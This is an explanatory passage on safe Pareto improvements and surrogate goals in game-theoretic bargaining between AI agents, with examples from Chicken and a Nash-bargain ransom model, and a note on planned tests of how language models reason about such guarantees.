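In Chicken, a driver can claim that they will certainly go straight, and so reject any compromise worth less than 5. If both drivers do this, they can't agree on an ordinary compromise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that a token game avoids this problem because it improves on whatever the default turns out to be. Neither driver has to say what they expect the default to be, so they gain nothing by lying about it.

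A real commitment is harder to deal with. Suppose farm A has already committed to breaching the embankment if talks fail, which moves the farms' agreement from (6, 6) to (7, 5). A safe improvement could replace the breach with something harmless but leave the agreement at (7, 5). Farm B would then do no worse than under the threat, but 1 tonne worse than if A had never made it. The guarantee therefore protects B from the damage of a breach but lets A keep the leverage it gained by threatening one.

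Surrogate goals, the forerunner of safe improvements, are meant to limit the damage from threats. B's AI could come to value a worthless scarecrow as much as B's barn. If A then threatens the scarecrow instead of the barn and carries out the threat, B's owner loses almost nothing.

However, this can strengthen A's position if the scarecrow is cheaper to attack. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models the ransom as a Nash bargain. Let T be the cost of the attack to the target, C its cost to A and α the credibility of the threat, from 0 to 1. The disagreement point is α(−T, −C), which gives a ransom of α(T − C)/2. With T = 10, C = 4 and α = 0.5, the ransom is 1.5. If attacking the scarecrow costs A only 2, the ransom rises to 2. The scarecrow should therefore be only slightly cheaper for A to attack, by just enough that A prefers it.

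The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. If B's AI sets its demands before adopting the goal, it already knows that the barn will be safe, so it can demand more than if it had adopted the goal first and had something to lose when setting its demands.

Even a default that nobody has manipulated may not be the right comparison. Aliceland might get a payoff of 2 by publicly committing its army before Bobbesia acts, if Bobbesia would then back down. The new instructions are at least as good as the old ones, but not necessarily better than every other strategy. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for safe improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues aim to show how to improve on any original strategy, which would narrow the gap.

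The 2025 paper *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* applies the same reasoning to an outsider who decides which game others will play. To choose between Chicken and a payment of $5 to each player, the outsider would have to predict how the players would play Chicken. For some other pairs of games, the outsider can tell that one always has the better outcome without predicting how they would be played. This could help compare the rules of a market or a voting system.

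There is little evidence yet about how language models handle these guarantees. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports anecdotally that current models mostly reason poorly about safe improvements, even when given substantial background material. It plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out a safe improvement later, first in conversations and then in negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents.
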